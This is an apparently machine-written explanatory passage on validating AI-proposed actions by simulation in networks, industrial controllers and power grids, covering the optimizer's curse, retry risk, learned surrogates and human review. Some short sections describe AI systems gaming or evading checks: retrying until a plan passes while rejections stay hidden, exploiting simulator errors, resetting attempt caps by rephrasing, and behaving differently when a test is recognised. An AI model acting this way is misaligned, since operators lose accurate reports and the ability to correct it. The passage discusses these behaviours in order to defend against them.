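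Hoyan has also wrongly approved a change because the acceptance criteria were incomplete. An operator correctly described what the change should do but forgot to require that everything else stay the same. The change altered other routes too, and the engineers had to undo it. Hoyan now adds the missing requirement by default. The same requirement exposed another mistake before it did any harm. An engineer wanted to move some traffic to a different internet provider but typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`. The router would have applied the change to all IPv6 addresses, not just those on the list. The intended routes moved as planned, so a check of those alone would have passed.

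### The dispute over network twins

Many suppliers now sell these checks as digital twins. Ivan Pepelnjak, a network engineer and trainer, argued against such twins in *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint* (2022). Most networks, he writes, have grown haphazardly over years or decades, so engineers can't pick out a small part that represents the rest. A virtual copy has to include every odd configuration, or it will miss the one that the change breaks. Someone also still has to write the tests. Pepelnjak does consider virtual labs useful, and far better than hoping a change will work, but he advises engineers to standardise their configurations first and then build a small lab.

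TM Forum's *Digital twins take the risk out of network operations* describes a twin based on Huawei software that China Mobile has adopted in Henan province. It reports that the twin can represent 6,000 network devices on one virtual machine, that a check takes under ten minutes, and that faults caused by human error during changes have fallen to zero. These figures come from organisations with an interest in the product, and the article doesn't give the earlier number of faults or the period covered. The twin is presumably a model, despite the article's use of the word "emulates", because a single virtual machine could hardly run 6,000 copies of manufacturers' software. It may therefore miss undocumented behaviour.

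EANTC, an independent laboratory in Berlin, tested a digital twin of a network as part of its 2026 interoperability event. EANTC's *Digital Twin* describes how Cisco's software modeled a laboratory network with equipment from several manufacturers. The testers simulated three changes: adding routers and links, failing a link, and changing a link's routing metric. They then made the same changes on the physical equipment, and the routing matched the prediction each time.

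This is good evidence that the twin copied the network correctly and could calculate paths across different makes of router. But a change in link cost leads to a standard shortest-path calculation, which is among the easier things to predict. EANTC reports no results for traffic load or for how long the routers took to settle, and none of the three tests involved route policies like the one on M1. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that the twin would have caught Alibaba's mistake.

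Pepelnjak's objection about needing a representative part of the network doesn't apply to Hoyan, which models Alibaba's whole wide-area network. Alibaba's experience supports another of his objections, since the change it had to undo passed only because the test was incomplete. His warning about hardware quirks applies to emulators as well as models. Building a tool like Hoyan also takes a lot of work. Alibaba has developed it since 2017, and the 2025 paper has 25 authors. A company with 50 routers can't do that, and may gain more from tidying up its configurations.

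### The audit tool that let a command through

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services disappeared from the internet. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the available capacity of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

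A second failure followed at Facebook's smaller sites, which run servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), the system that turns internet names into addresses. These servers stop announcing themselves over BGP if they can't reach the data centres, since that suggests an unhealthy connection. The rule makes sense when one site loses its link and the others can take over. But all the sites had lost their connection to the data centres at once, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing themselves. They were still running, but nobody could reach them. A simulation that disconnected one site at a time would not have revealed this problem.

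Repairs were slow because the engineers' remote access and many of their internal tools depended on the failed network. They had to travel to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to get in and to modify the equipment. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic might have overloaded electrical systems. Facebook had practised the loss of a whole region, which helped with this stage, but had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the summary of a talk by a Facebook reliability manager.

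The audit tool should have stopped the command but didn't. The public record doesn't explain how the tool worked or what the bug was, and the company declined to add anything when the magazine Communications of the ACM asked. It is therefore unclear whether the tool simulated the command's effects or only compared the command with a list of rules.

Operators can look for bugs in a check by regularly giving it commands it should reject, in a test environment isolated from the live system. Facebook doesn't say whether it did this. Its engineers issued the command to measure capacity, which an AI agent connected to such a network might reasonably class as a harmless diagnostic step. If an operator exempts diagnostic commands from the simulation check, someone has to establish what each command does on the router, whatever its stated purpose.

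### Language models that write configurations

Early experiments with language models and routers relied on the same verifiers. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), Mondal, Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a Cisco router's configuration into the language used by Juniper, another manufacturer. The first draft had errors that they thought would get a human operator fired.

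They then added a loop. Batfish looked for syntax errors, and a program called Campion compared the behaviour of the translation with that of the original. A simple script turned each error into a plain-English instruction for GPT-4. After about 20 automatic prompts and two from a person, neither program found any more errors. (The researchers had no access to GPT-4's programming interface, so they pasted in the "automatic" prompts by hand.)

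Using the automatic prompts, GPT-4 fixed six of the eight kinds of error. The other two required more specific help. In one, the translation passed on some routes that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing when told of the difference, but it fixed the error when a person specified which condition to add. Sometimes it fixed one error and introduced another, or brought back one it had already fixed, so the check had to restart after each correction.

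In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote configurations for seven routers connecting a customer to several internet providers. The providers had to be able to reach the customer but not one another. When the researchers stated this as one rule for the whole network and reported failures as example packets, GPT-4 switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave it a separate rule for each router, because each error message then pointed to a particular policy. This method took about six automatic prompts for every human one.

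These ratios don't measure accuracy. As Mondal and colleagues note, a better model would need fewer automatic corrections, so its ratio could be lower. Each ratio also comes from a single task, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The finding that precise error messages help is more likely than the ratios to hold for newer models.

Translation is unusually easy to check because the original configuration defines the right answer. For new policies, which have no original, *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes a tool in which GPT-4 writes one new step of a route policy from a user's request. GPT-4 also turns the request into a formal specification, and Batfish tests the step against it. The process repeats until the step passes or the tool reaches a limit on attempts.

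GPT-4 writes both the step and the specification, so the same misreading of the request may appear in both. If the user asks for routes "from the east" and GPT-4 applies that to the wrong group of routers, both will contain the wrong group and the step will pass. The test catches a step that doesn't match GPT-4's interpretation, but a person has to confirm that the interpretation is correct.

The tool does ask the user how a new step should interact with the existing ones, which is another source of error. Suppose a policy already rejects every route from a certain partner, and the user asks to accept and relabel a group of routes that includes some of the partner's. The router accepts those routes if the new step comes before the rejection, and still rejects them if it comes after. The step itself is correct in either position, and the request doesn't specify which one the user wants. The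 tool shows the user an example route that the two versions would treat differently and asks which result is right. Answering takes less effort than writing a formal specification, and the user doesn't have to know about the conflict beforehand.

### Programs for industrial controllers

Pumps, valves and conveyor belts are usually controlled by a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Changing the program, like changing a router's configuration, affects how the equipment will respond later. If an AI writes the program, engineers can test it in four stages before it runs a real machine.

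Suppose the invented town asks an AI for a program to fill its water tank. The pump should start when the level drops below 2 m and stop at 6 m, the tank's maximum. It should never run when a pressure switch shows too little water at its inlet, because running dry would damage it. The AI's program has three faults. A manual start button bypasses the pressure switch. The program counts pulses from a flow meter but may miss some. And it is written for a level sensor that measures from 0 to 8 m, but the tank's sensor measures from 0 to 10 m.

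Compilation, the first stage, translates the program into instructions for the controller. It catches misspelt names and text where a number should be. It doesn't catch any of the three faults, because the code containing them is valid.

The second stage is formal checking. A program called a model checker explores every sequence of inputs its model allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For example, it finds that pressing the manual button breaks the rule "the pump never runs while the pressure switch shows low pressure". This is more thorough than trying examples, but it covers only the rules someone has written. A rule about the water level would also need a model of the tank, since the controller's program doesn't specify how fast water rises.

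Next, engineers run the compiled program on a virtual controller, which imitates the real one on an ordinary computer, and connect it to a simulated tank. This shows how timers and restarts work over a day of filling and emptying. But a virtual controller may run faster than the real one, or receive each simulated pulse just as it reads its inputs, so it can count pulses that the real one would miss. If the flow meter's pulses last 5 milliseconds and the real controller reads its inputs every 20 milliseconds, it will miss most of them.

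The fourth stage, hardware in the loop, can reveal this. As in the inverter tests described earlier, the real controller receives simulated signals, here from the meter and the tank. It reads them at its actual speed, through its own circuits, and its count is too low.

The sensor fault can survive all four stages. The sensor reports the level as a current from 4 to 20 milliamperes (mA), with 4 meaning empty and 20 meaning the top of its range. The program expects a range of 8 m, so it stops the pump at

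4 + 16 × (6 / 8) = 16 mA.

On a sensor with a range of 10 m, 16 mA means

10 × (16 − 4) / 16 = 7.5 m,

so the tank overflows before the pump stops. If the simulated tank uses the correct range, the third stage exposes the fault. But if the engineers took the range from the same outdated document as the AI, the simulated sensor and the program agree, and the simulated pump stops at exactly 6 m. Hardware in the loop gives the same result, because the simulator sends the real controller the wrong current for each level.

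A virtual controller can show what the program does with a given set of readings, but not whether the real sensor produces those readings, whether a worn valve closes on command, or whether real water behaves like the simulated water. Someone has to compare the controller's reading with the actual depth of water in the tank to find a sensor fault.

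## What a pass proves when an AI searches for one

A pass is weaker evidence if the AI searched for a plan that would pass. When an engineer draws up one plan and then simulates it, the result is new information. Software that simulates thousands of plans and submits the one with the best result has already used the simulator to choose the plan, so any simulator error that made the plan look good in the search will make it look good again in the check.

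### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose a simulator estimates how much each of ten switching plans would relieve an overloaded line. The estimates are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the ten plans are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error. On average, its estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 MW. The average overestimate rises to 2.5 standard deviations for 100 plans and 3.2 for 1,000.

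The effect doesn't depend on the plans being equal. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose plan A has the highest estimate and plan B is truly the best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least B's error. B's error is zero on average, because which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. A's error is therefore zero or more on average.

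The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ in merit, because luck then has less effect on which one is chosen. With three equally good plans, it averages 0.85 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.54 if the plans' true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant found an error in their simulation.

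Correlated errors also reduce the average overestimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times as large, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. With perfect correlation it disappears, because an error that raises every estimate equally gives no plan an advantage. But this doesn't make the check safer. If the demand forecast is too low, every plan looks better than it is, and an operator can't avoid the error by choosing the second-best or third-best plan.

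The switching search by Westerbeck and colleagues scored 768,064 plans. If the plans were all equally good and their scoring errors were independent, the best-scoring plan would look better than it is by about 4.8 standard deviations of that error. Neither condition holds on a real grid, so the true figure is probably much smaller. Still, picking the best-scoring plans probably explains why some candidates looked good in the quick approximation and then failed the full power flow. This would happen even if the approximation had no bias.

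Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and pull it toward what similar plans have achieved:

adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true relief from similar plans, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's error. If similar plans relieve 40 MW on average, and τ and σ are both 10 MW, the corrected estimate for a predicted relief of 70 MW is 55 MW. This correction removes the bias if m, τ and σ are right. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these values. A record of predicted and measured flows could supply them for routine switching, but not for the unusual plans that a search tends to find.

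Ben-Haim's alternative needs less information. The operator sets a minimum acceptable result and prefers the plan that would still meet it under the largest errors. Suppose one plan is predicted to exceed the minimum by 30 MW, with a typical error of 15 MW, and another by 20 MW, with a typical error of 5 MW. The first would still meet the minimum with an error twice its typical size, and the second with an error four times its typical size. The operator should therefore choose the second, even though its predicted result is worse.

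### Trying until something passes

An agent such as Grid-Agent, which proposes a new plan whenever its validator rejects one, gets many chances to pass. Suppose every plan it can propose is unsafe, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

However, if half the proposals are safe and the check misses 1% of the harmful ones, the formula in the first section shows that about 1% of accepted plans are harmful. Retrying doesn't change this percentage, because each new attempt has the same odds. The percentage rises to about 50% if 99 out of 100 proposals are harmful, and to 100% if all of them are.

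Retrying is therefore most dangerous when hardly any action available on the grid is safe. If the AI had only one attempt, the operator would almost certainly see a rejection and learn how bad the situation is. If the AI retries until a plan passes and the rejections stay hidden, the operator sees only the pass. The operator should see the number of attempts along with the result, because a plan that passed on the first attempt deserves more trust than one that passed on the sixtieth.

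More attempts don't add risk when the same simulator error decides the result of all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator has the wrong rating for a line, and that this error would let every unsafe plan through. A hundred attempts then carry the same 1% risk as one, because either all of them pass or none do. But more attempts can increase the risk if the simulator is wrong about only one corner of the grid and the agent reads the reasons for each rejection. Its attempts are then not independent, because the rejections steer it away from the places where the simulator is right and toward that corner.

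Capping the number of attempts lowers the risk. With five attempts instead of 100, the risk in the independent case is 4.9%. The cap has to apply to the whole problem, because an agent could otherwise reset the count by rephrasing its request.

### Plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes

This problem is well known to researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an AI to dodge fireballs in a video game, letting it practise only in a learned simulator of the game. In one version, the AI learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing. It survived almost to the time limit in the simulator but did no better than random moves in the real game. When the researchers made the simulator's predictions more random, the trick became unreliable, and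 the AI did much better in the real game.

The AI could exploit the error without understanding that it was doing so, because it kept whatever scored well and exploiting the error scored well. A grid benchmark can reward the same kind of behaviour, as it did when Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller kept lines disconnected.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. Developers often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Suppose an ensemble predicts that one plan will relieve 60 MW, with a spread of 25 MW between models, and that another will relieve 50 MW, with a spread of 5 MW. If the penalty equals the spread, the scores are 35 and 45, and the second plan ranks higher. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller used an ensemble in a similar way.

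Models that learned from the same data are likely to share mistakes, so a second simulator helps more if different people built it and it uses different data. If two simulators each miss 1% of unsafe plans independently, both miss only 0.01%. An AI that tries 100 unsafe plans then has about a 1% chance of getting at least one past both, compared with 63% for a single simulator. If a shared error, such as a wrong breaker position, lets 0.2% of unsafe plans through both, that chance rises to 18%.

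The operator must also keep the second simulator out of the search. If the AI sees that simulator's results and revises the plan until it passes both, the AI is searching for errors that the two simulators share. The operator can avoid this by running the second simulator once, on the final plan, and stopping to look for the cause if the plan fails.

### Errors that grow over a long plan

So far each plan has been a single action. Small errors can grow over a plan that covers a day or a week, because an error in the first hour changes the starting point for every hour after it. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on that growth.

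Score one point for every hour in which the system stays safe. Let q be the largest chance, in any hour and whatever the system's condition, that the model's prediction of the next hour parts from reality. For a plan of H hours, the usual form of the lemma limits the error in the predicted score to

q × H(H − 1) / 2.

The formula adds up the later hours that a mistake in each hour can affect. A mistake in the first hour can affect the other H − 1 hours, one in the second can affect H − 2, and so on, so the limit grows with roughly the square of the plan's length. Errors in scoring an hour, rather than in predicting the next one, add up only in proportion to the length.

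Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some mistakes twice, since a prediction that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. At least a share 1 − q of the agreement between model and reality survives each hour, so at least (1 − q)ᵗ survives t hours. Adding up what is lost gives a lower limit,

H − (1 − (1 − q)ᴴ) / q.

| Length of plan | Usual limit on the error (hours) | Lobel and Parr's limit (hours) | Lobel and Parr's limit as a share of the plan |
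|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.8 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 1 week | 140 | 86 | 51% |
| 30 days | 2,588 | 620 | 86% |

*For q = 1% and no scoring errors.*

For a 30-day plan, the usual upper limit on how long the model could be wrong is more than 30 days, so it is uninformative. Even under the tighter limit, a model that is right 99% of the time from one hour to the next could be wrong for about half of a week.

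Lobel and Parr describe a case that reaches the limit, so lowering it further requires assuming more about the system. In a power grid, the equivalent case is a model that predicts a line will stay in service all week, when the real line has a 1% chance of tripping each hour and nobody can restore it. The error grows less in many systems. For example, if a water tank refills to the same level every night, the day's error doesn't carry over. An operator can also reduce the error by measuring the real system each hour and simulating the rest of the plan again, as long as the first hours did nothing irreversible.

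Lobel and Parr show that the plan that scores best in a model may fall short of the truly best plan by up to twice the limit on the model's error in scoring a single plan. The model may overrate the chosen plan by as much as that limit and underrate the best plan by the same amount.

All this requires a value of q that holds in every condition, and nobody has one for a live grid. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that needs only the model's average error on its training data, but adds a term for how far the new plan departs from the behaviour that produced that data. Low average error is therefore a weak guarantee for a plan unlike anything the operators have done before.

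### What 300 clean trials show

An operator could count failures instead of bounding the error in theory. Suppose 300 actions pass the simulation check and none causes harm when carried out. If the true rate of harm were 1%, 300 clean trials would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 1%. With more trials and still no harm, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

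An operator who carries out 1,000 actions a day could still see ten failures a day at that rate. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a year, the operator would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of later use. Three hundred actions from the same calm week resemble one long trial more than 300 separate ones. If the same simulator is used to approve the actions and check their outcomes, no number of trials will reveal a false pass.

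Rare events are hard to represent in trials. Suppose the check always fails in a condition that affects one action in 10,000. A set of 300 trials has a 97% chance of containing no such action, but at 1,000 actions a day the condition comes up every ten days on average. The failures can also cluster, because a storm or a heatwave affects every action taken while it lasts, when the grid has the least margin to absorb them.

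Combinations of conditions are even harder to test. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a line out of service or a plant running on backup controls, can combine in about a million ways. Trials may cover each condition separately and still miss the combination that matters, as with the repeated voltage dips in Virginia. Engineers can test rare conditions on purpose, but they should report those results separately, because hundreds of successful trials in calm weather would otherwise hide a few failures in storms.

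Test results are harder to generalise from when an AI searches for plans, because it doesn't draw them at random from the kind that engineers tested. An update to the AI may change which plans it finds, so engineers have to start counting trials again. An AI tested as an agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the trials unrepresentative no matter how many engineers ran.

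### Simulators that learn from other simulators

Learned simulators, which save time in training controllers for water networks, also exist for power grids. Developers run an ordinary solver on many combinations of demand, generation and line outages, then train a neural network to predict the solver's answers. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) describes tools for creating such data and training on it. During training, the network fills in some values that have been hidden from each solved case, with a penalty for answers that violate the power balance. The penalty makes such violations smaller but doesn't rule them out.

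Southern California Edison, a large American utility, has worked with the company ThinkLabs AI on a learned simulator for connection requests. The Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* repeats the companies' claims that the models train in minutes per circuit and calculate a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. That is nearly 5,000 power flows a second, if each hour on each circuit counts as one. They also say a report with recommendations takes under 90 seconds, compared with an average of six hours of engineers' work. The article gives no error figures. The work concerns planning, where an engineer has time to catch a mistake before anyone builds anything.

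Whether such speeds justify a learned simulator depends on how fast ordinary solvers are. Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026) compared nine physics-based solvers with three learned ones in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*. The fastest physics-based solver handled several hundred times as many cases per second as the slowest, so a developer can make a learned simulator look fast by comparing it with a slow solver. The fastest learned solver was faster than the best physics-based solver running on a single processor core, but not when that solver used the whole processor. Donnot and colleagues work for the French grid operator RTE and wrote some of the fastest software in the comparison, including a new solver for graphics processors. They accept that learned models may save more time on harder problems, such as optimal power flow, which means finding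 the cheapest safe output for every power station.

GENCO, the most accurate learned model found for the comparison, was much less accurate where accuracy mattered most, in cases close to the point where the power flow has no solution. In its published results on a standard 118-bus network, the average power imbalance per bus was 0.0027 per unit, over a thousand times the error of an ordinary solver. In the cases near that point, it rose to 0.22, about 80 times as much. On the customary 100 MVA base, that is an imbalance of 22 MVA at the average bus.

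A simulator's average error can be low even when a few of its answers are badly wrong. Suppose a learned simulator is off by 0.5 MW on 995 plans and by 100 MW on the other five. Its average error is about 1 MW. But if the five large errors make those plans look better than they are, a search for the best plan will find them.

### Outside the training data

A grid foundation model is a learned simulator trained on many grids, with the aim that it also works on grids outside its training data. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three publicly available models: GENCO, LUMINA and Microsoft's GridSFM. They compared them with the linear version of the power flow equations, which a useful model should beat.

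Near the change, a version of GENCO with extra training on the 118-bus grid became up to 5.5 times less accurate after line outages and up to 20 times less accurate after a line was added, though it still beat the linear version. Added lines were probably harder because the training data include grids with lines missing but none with lines added. Accuracy on the changed grids stopped improving after 10,000 training cases of the same kind, although the developers went up to 250,000.

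This matters for a simulation check because switching changes the grid's connections. If a line was open in all the training data, closing it has the same effect on the model as adding a new line. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) warns more generally that a model trained on one arrangement of lines can fail as soon as an outage or a switching action changes that arrangement.

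Heavy demand also caused errors. The training data covered loads up to about 1.25 times normal. Beyond that, GENCO's predicted voltage at the weakest bus fell much more slowly than the true voltage, so the grid looked healthier than it was. At the point where the power flow equations no longer have a solution, GENCO's errors were a hundred to a thousand times larger than within the training range. GridSFM still gave answers when demand was 10% above the highest level for which any acceptable dispatch existed, whereas an ordinary solver would have reported that it found no solution.

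Some of the failures came with no warning sign. LUMINA doesn't receive a line's electrical characteristics as input, so it gave the same answer when the researchers made lines six times longer. It went from five times more accurate than the linear version to 1.8 times less accurate. Putting its answers back into the power balance equations is quick, but it would not have caught this, because the answers were also out of balance by 136 MW on the original grid, and that figure did not change as the errors grew.

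LUMINA also did badly on a grid it wasn't trained on, even though that grid's size and other measured properties were within the range of its training grids. Its errors in generator output were 17 times those of the linear version. Similarity on a few such measures is therefore poor evidence that a model will work on a utility's own grid.

An independent benchmark of GridSFM shows that a model can come close to the optimal cost and still give unsafe answers. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested it on 500 cases for each of two artificial grids, one laid out over Texas and one over South Carolina. After extra training on 100 Texas cases, the cost of its dispatch typically differed from the optimum by 0.44%. Yet 24% of the answers overloaded at least one line, and power at the worst-balanced bus was typically off by 89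 MW. On the South Carolina grid, every answer overloaded at least one line, even after training on 1,000 cases.

GridSFM also estimates whether a case has any solution. None of the Texas versions flagged either of the two cases where the ordinary solvers failed, and the untrained South Carolina version flagged all 500. The warning was useless here, but there were too few unsolvable cases to show how well it might work elsewhere.

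Kemabonta and colleagues found the model most useful for giving an ordinary solver a starting guess. With a guess from the best-trained version, the solver finished the South Carolina cases 1.55 times as fast. A guess from the linear equations did nearly as well, at 1.48 times, and needed no training. On the Texas cases, the model's guess helped less than the linear one. These speedups don't count the time taken to produce the guess.

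Jolotia and Pareek report better results for GridSFM on some of their tests, but they ran a physics-based power flow on its proposed generator settings before judging them, whereas Kemabonta and colleagues judged its answers without that step. The difference suggests using a learned simulator to screen thousands of plans and an ordinary solver to test the few that remain. This protects against false passes that come from the learned model alone. It doesn't recover good plans that the learned model wrongly rejected, and the solver may also have errors.

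### Plans that pass separately

Suppose two operators each plan to add 30 MW of flow to a line with 40 MW to spare. Each plan passes its own check, but carrying out both would add 60 MW and overload the line.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) examines what might happen as more operators use AI. It is a RAND working paper and has not been peer reviewed. The players in the game are power producers and companies that manage many customers' demand. In each round, the software picks one player, who may change how much to produce or consume. Players usually choose what pays them best but sometimes choose badly at random. Every player also pays a penalty if total production and consumption don't match, so one player's mistake hurts all the others.

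The researchers modelled four advantages that AI might bring: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of picking the best option. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds. Only the wider choice caused problems. It let players with AI jump to any level of production or consumption, while players without AI could make only small changes.

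Total welfare rose slowly and stayed high when few players used AI. As more players used it, welfare rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it later fell to a much worse outcome. A player with AI could make a large mistake, and the next player often couldn't make up for it because that player was the wrong type, could make only small changes, or also made a mistake. Players without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small. The paper doesn't establish how many AI users are too many. In one place, it describes six of each type as quick and stable but refers to the graph for three.

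When the researchers limited AI users to small changes as well, the runs became stable and avoided the worst outcome, but welfare settled below the level it had reached with only a few unrestricted AI users.

In this model, having "AI" means little more than being free to make large changes. The same falls occurred in the researchers' version of the original game, where every player had that freedom and nobody had AI. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the players don't simulate their actions on a grid. RAND's popular summary describes simulations of "a working power grid", which makes the model sound closer to a real grid than it is. The study gives a reason to limit how much any one action may change, but it doesn't measure how real operators would interact.

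The example of the two 30 MW plans can be explained without game theory. AI makes such conflicts more likely because several operators' software may find the same spare capacity at the same time, much as airlines' software may pick the same empty route. Testing every combination of pending actions soon becomes impossible as the number of actions grows. A simpler method is to check actions one at a time and include every approved action in the copy before checking the next, even if nobody has carried it out yet. The second plan would then fail because only 10 MW would be left. Between companies, this method works only if operators share their approved plans promptly, which E.ON failed to do before the European disturbance of 2006.

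## From a passed simulation to the live system

After a plan passes simulation, operators can test it further before it reaches live equipment, and they can limit the damage if the simulator was wrong. Which of these precautions are possible depends on the action. Engineers can try a new configuration on one router out of 2,000, but they can't partly open a circuit breaker to test the effect.

### Tests that leave the live system alone

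Hardware-in-the-loop tests, like the one that revealed the missed flow-meter pulses in the tank program, are worth the effort for control software that will run for months. They add little for a single switching order, because the breaker's controls are already known to work. GE Vernova, which supplies power-plant controls, offers a virtual version of its control system for testing updates before installation. The company says the virtual system uses the same control engine as the physical hardware, but a wrong assumption about a sensor could still go undetected.

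A shadow run, like the planned air traffic trial, gives the operator time to compare the simulator's predictions with the results of actions that staff take. After a few months the operator has an error bound for routine actions, meaning the largest difference to expect between prediction and measurement. The bound may be too small for the unusual plans that an AI search finds, and the shadow run can't show what any of the AI's actions would have done.

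### How much room a plan needs

The operator can use that bound in a simple rule: carry out a plan only if

limit − predicted value > error bound.

The left-hand side is the plan's margin. Plan B for the three-bus grid discharged 60 MW from a battery and had a margin of zero, because line 1–3 would carry exactly its 90 MW rating if another line failed. If the AI now proposes discharging 68 MW, the lines have to deliver only 82 MW. Line 1–3 would carry all of it if either of the other lines failed, so the margin is 8 MW.

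Suppose also that in 300 earlier actions the flow on line 1–3 never exceeded the prediction by more than 4 MW. Those readings come from the intact grid, where line 1–3 carries two thirds of the power that the lines deliver. After a failure it carries all of it, so if wrong demand forecasts caused the errors, a 4 MW error on the intact grid would become 6 MW. The plan goes ahead because its 8 MW margin exceeds 6 MW. A discharge of 64 MW would leave a margin of only 4 MW, which is too small. The larger discharge still isn't certain to be safe, because 300 actions within the bound are compatible with a larger error in about 1% of cases.

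The comparison continues once the battery starts. The simulator predicts 54.7 MW on line 1–3 with every line in service, so the operator should stop if the meter shows more than 58.7 MW. Suppose it shows 63 MW. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the lines are delivering 94.5 MW, and the next failure could overload line 1–3 by 4.5 MW. The rest of the plan, and any other plans that the same simulator has passed, should wait until someone finds the cause. The operator should also stop if the reading is far below the prediction, because the same error may mean that another line is carrying more power than predicted.

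*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a program that applies no margin. The program simulates each command on a 14-bus model grid and releases it only if the result respects every limit. A random generator stood in for an AI under attack and chose harmful commands about 84% of the time. With an exact model, the program stopped all 421 harmful commands. This result was guaranteed because the same model also determined which commands counted as harmful.

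Rafy then made the real line ratings lower than the modelled ones. The program accepted 10% of the harmful commands when the real ratings were 5% lower, and 30% when they were 20% lower. With random errors of up to 20% in the demand at each bus, it accepted only 5.6%, since errors at different buses partly cancelled out. Cutting the modelled ratings by 20% would have stopped every harmful command accepted because of the wrong ratings, but it would also reject good commands whenever the original ratings were right. Rafy recommends such margins but did not test them.

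### What a reviewer can add

Many suppliers keep a person between the AI and the controls. According to Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, such AI supports operators' decisions and does not directly control the process. Human review protects the plant only if reviewers notice errors in plans labelled "simulated and passed", and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

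The indirect evidence is mixed. Rafy mentions that repeated AI suggestions risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without enough checking. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, report that people at first assume a machine is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes errors. A check with few errors may therefore make its reviewers less attentive. In the invented figures used earlier, one passed plan in 2,000 is harmful, so a reviewer who sees ten passed plans a day would meet a harmful one about every 200 days.

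Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested a reviewer, but it was another language model. Their AI agents responded to 20 equipment faults in a simulated chemical plant, with five ways of checking the agents' commands. In one series, the plant shut down in nine scenarios without a check and in eleven with the reviewer. The reviewer approved some commands that preceded a shutdown and rejected others that could have helped. In another series, the reviewer did slightly better than no check. They ran each combination only once, so these small differences may be due to chance. They also point out that a language model reviewing another language model's proposal may repeat its mistakes.

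An operator could use a training simulator to measure how a "passed" label affects human reviewers. Staff would all judge the same set of plans, some with planted errors, but only half the staff would see the label. The operator would then compare how many errors each group found.

Reviewers can add most when they know something that isn't in the simulation, such as a crew working beside the line. They can't find a wrong breaker position from a screen that only repeats the simulated flows. A more useful screen would show the age of the data, the smallest margin, the number of rejected attempts and the kinds of failure that nobody simulated.

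### Starting small and going back

Depending on the equipment, the operator can sometimes release an approved change to a small part of the system first. This limits the harm if the simulator was wrong, and the operator can use measurements from that part to decide whether to continue.

| Action | Can it start small? | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a generator's output | Yes, a few megawatts at a time | Usually, as fast as the generator allows |
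| Open a line's breaker | No | Only if nothing else has tripped meanwhile |
| Trip a generator | No | No; a large steam unit may need hours to restart |
| Change a pump schedule | Yes, for one pump or one night | Mostly, but a low tank takes hours to refill |
| Send contaminated water into the mains | No safe amount | No; the utility has to warn people and flush the pipes |
| Retime traffic signals | Yes, at one junction | Yes, but the queue remains for a while |
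| Change router configurations | Yes, on one router | Usually, if engineers can still reach the router |

A small release can also miss the fault. If a new configuration crashes one router in 200, a trial on ten routers has a 95% chance of showing no crashes. Some effects appear only at full scale, such as drivers switching to a faster route. Others appear only after hours, such as the low pressure in the invented town. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand how long to wait and which measurements to watch, using the simulation to estimate when harm would appear.

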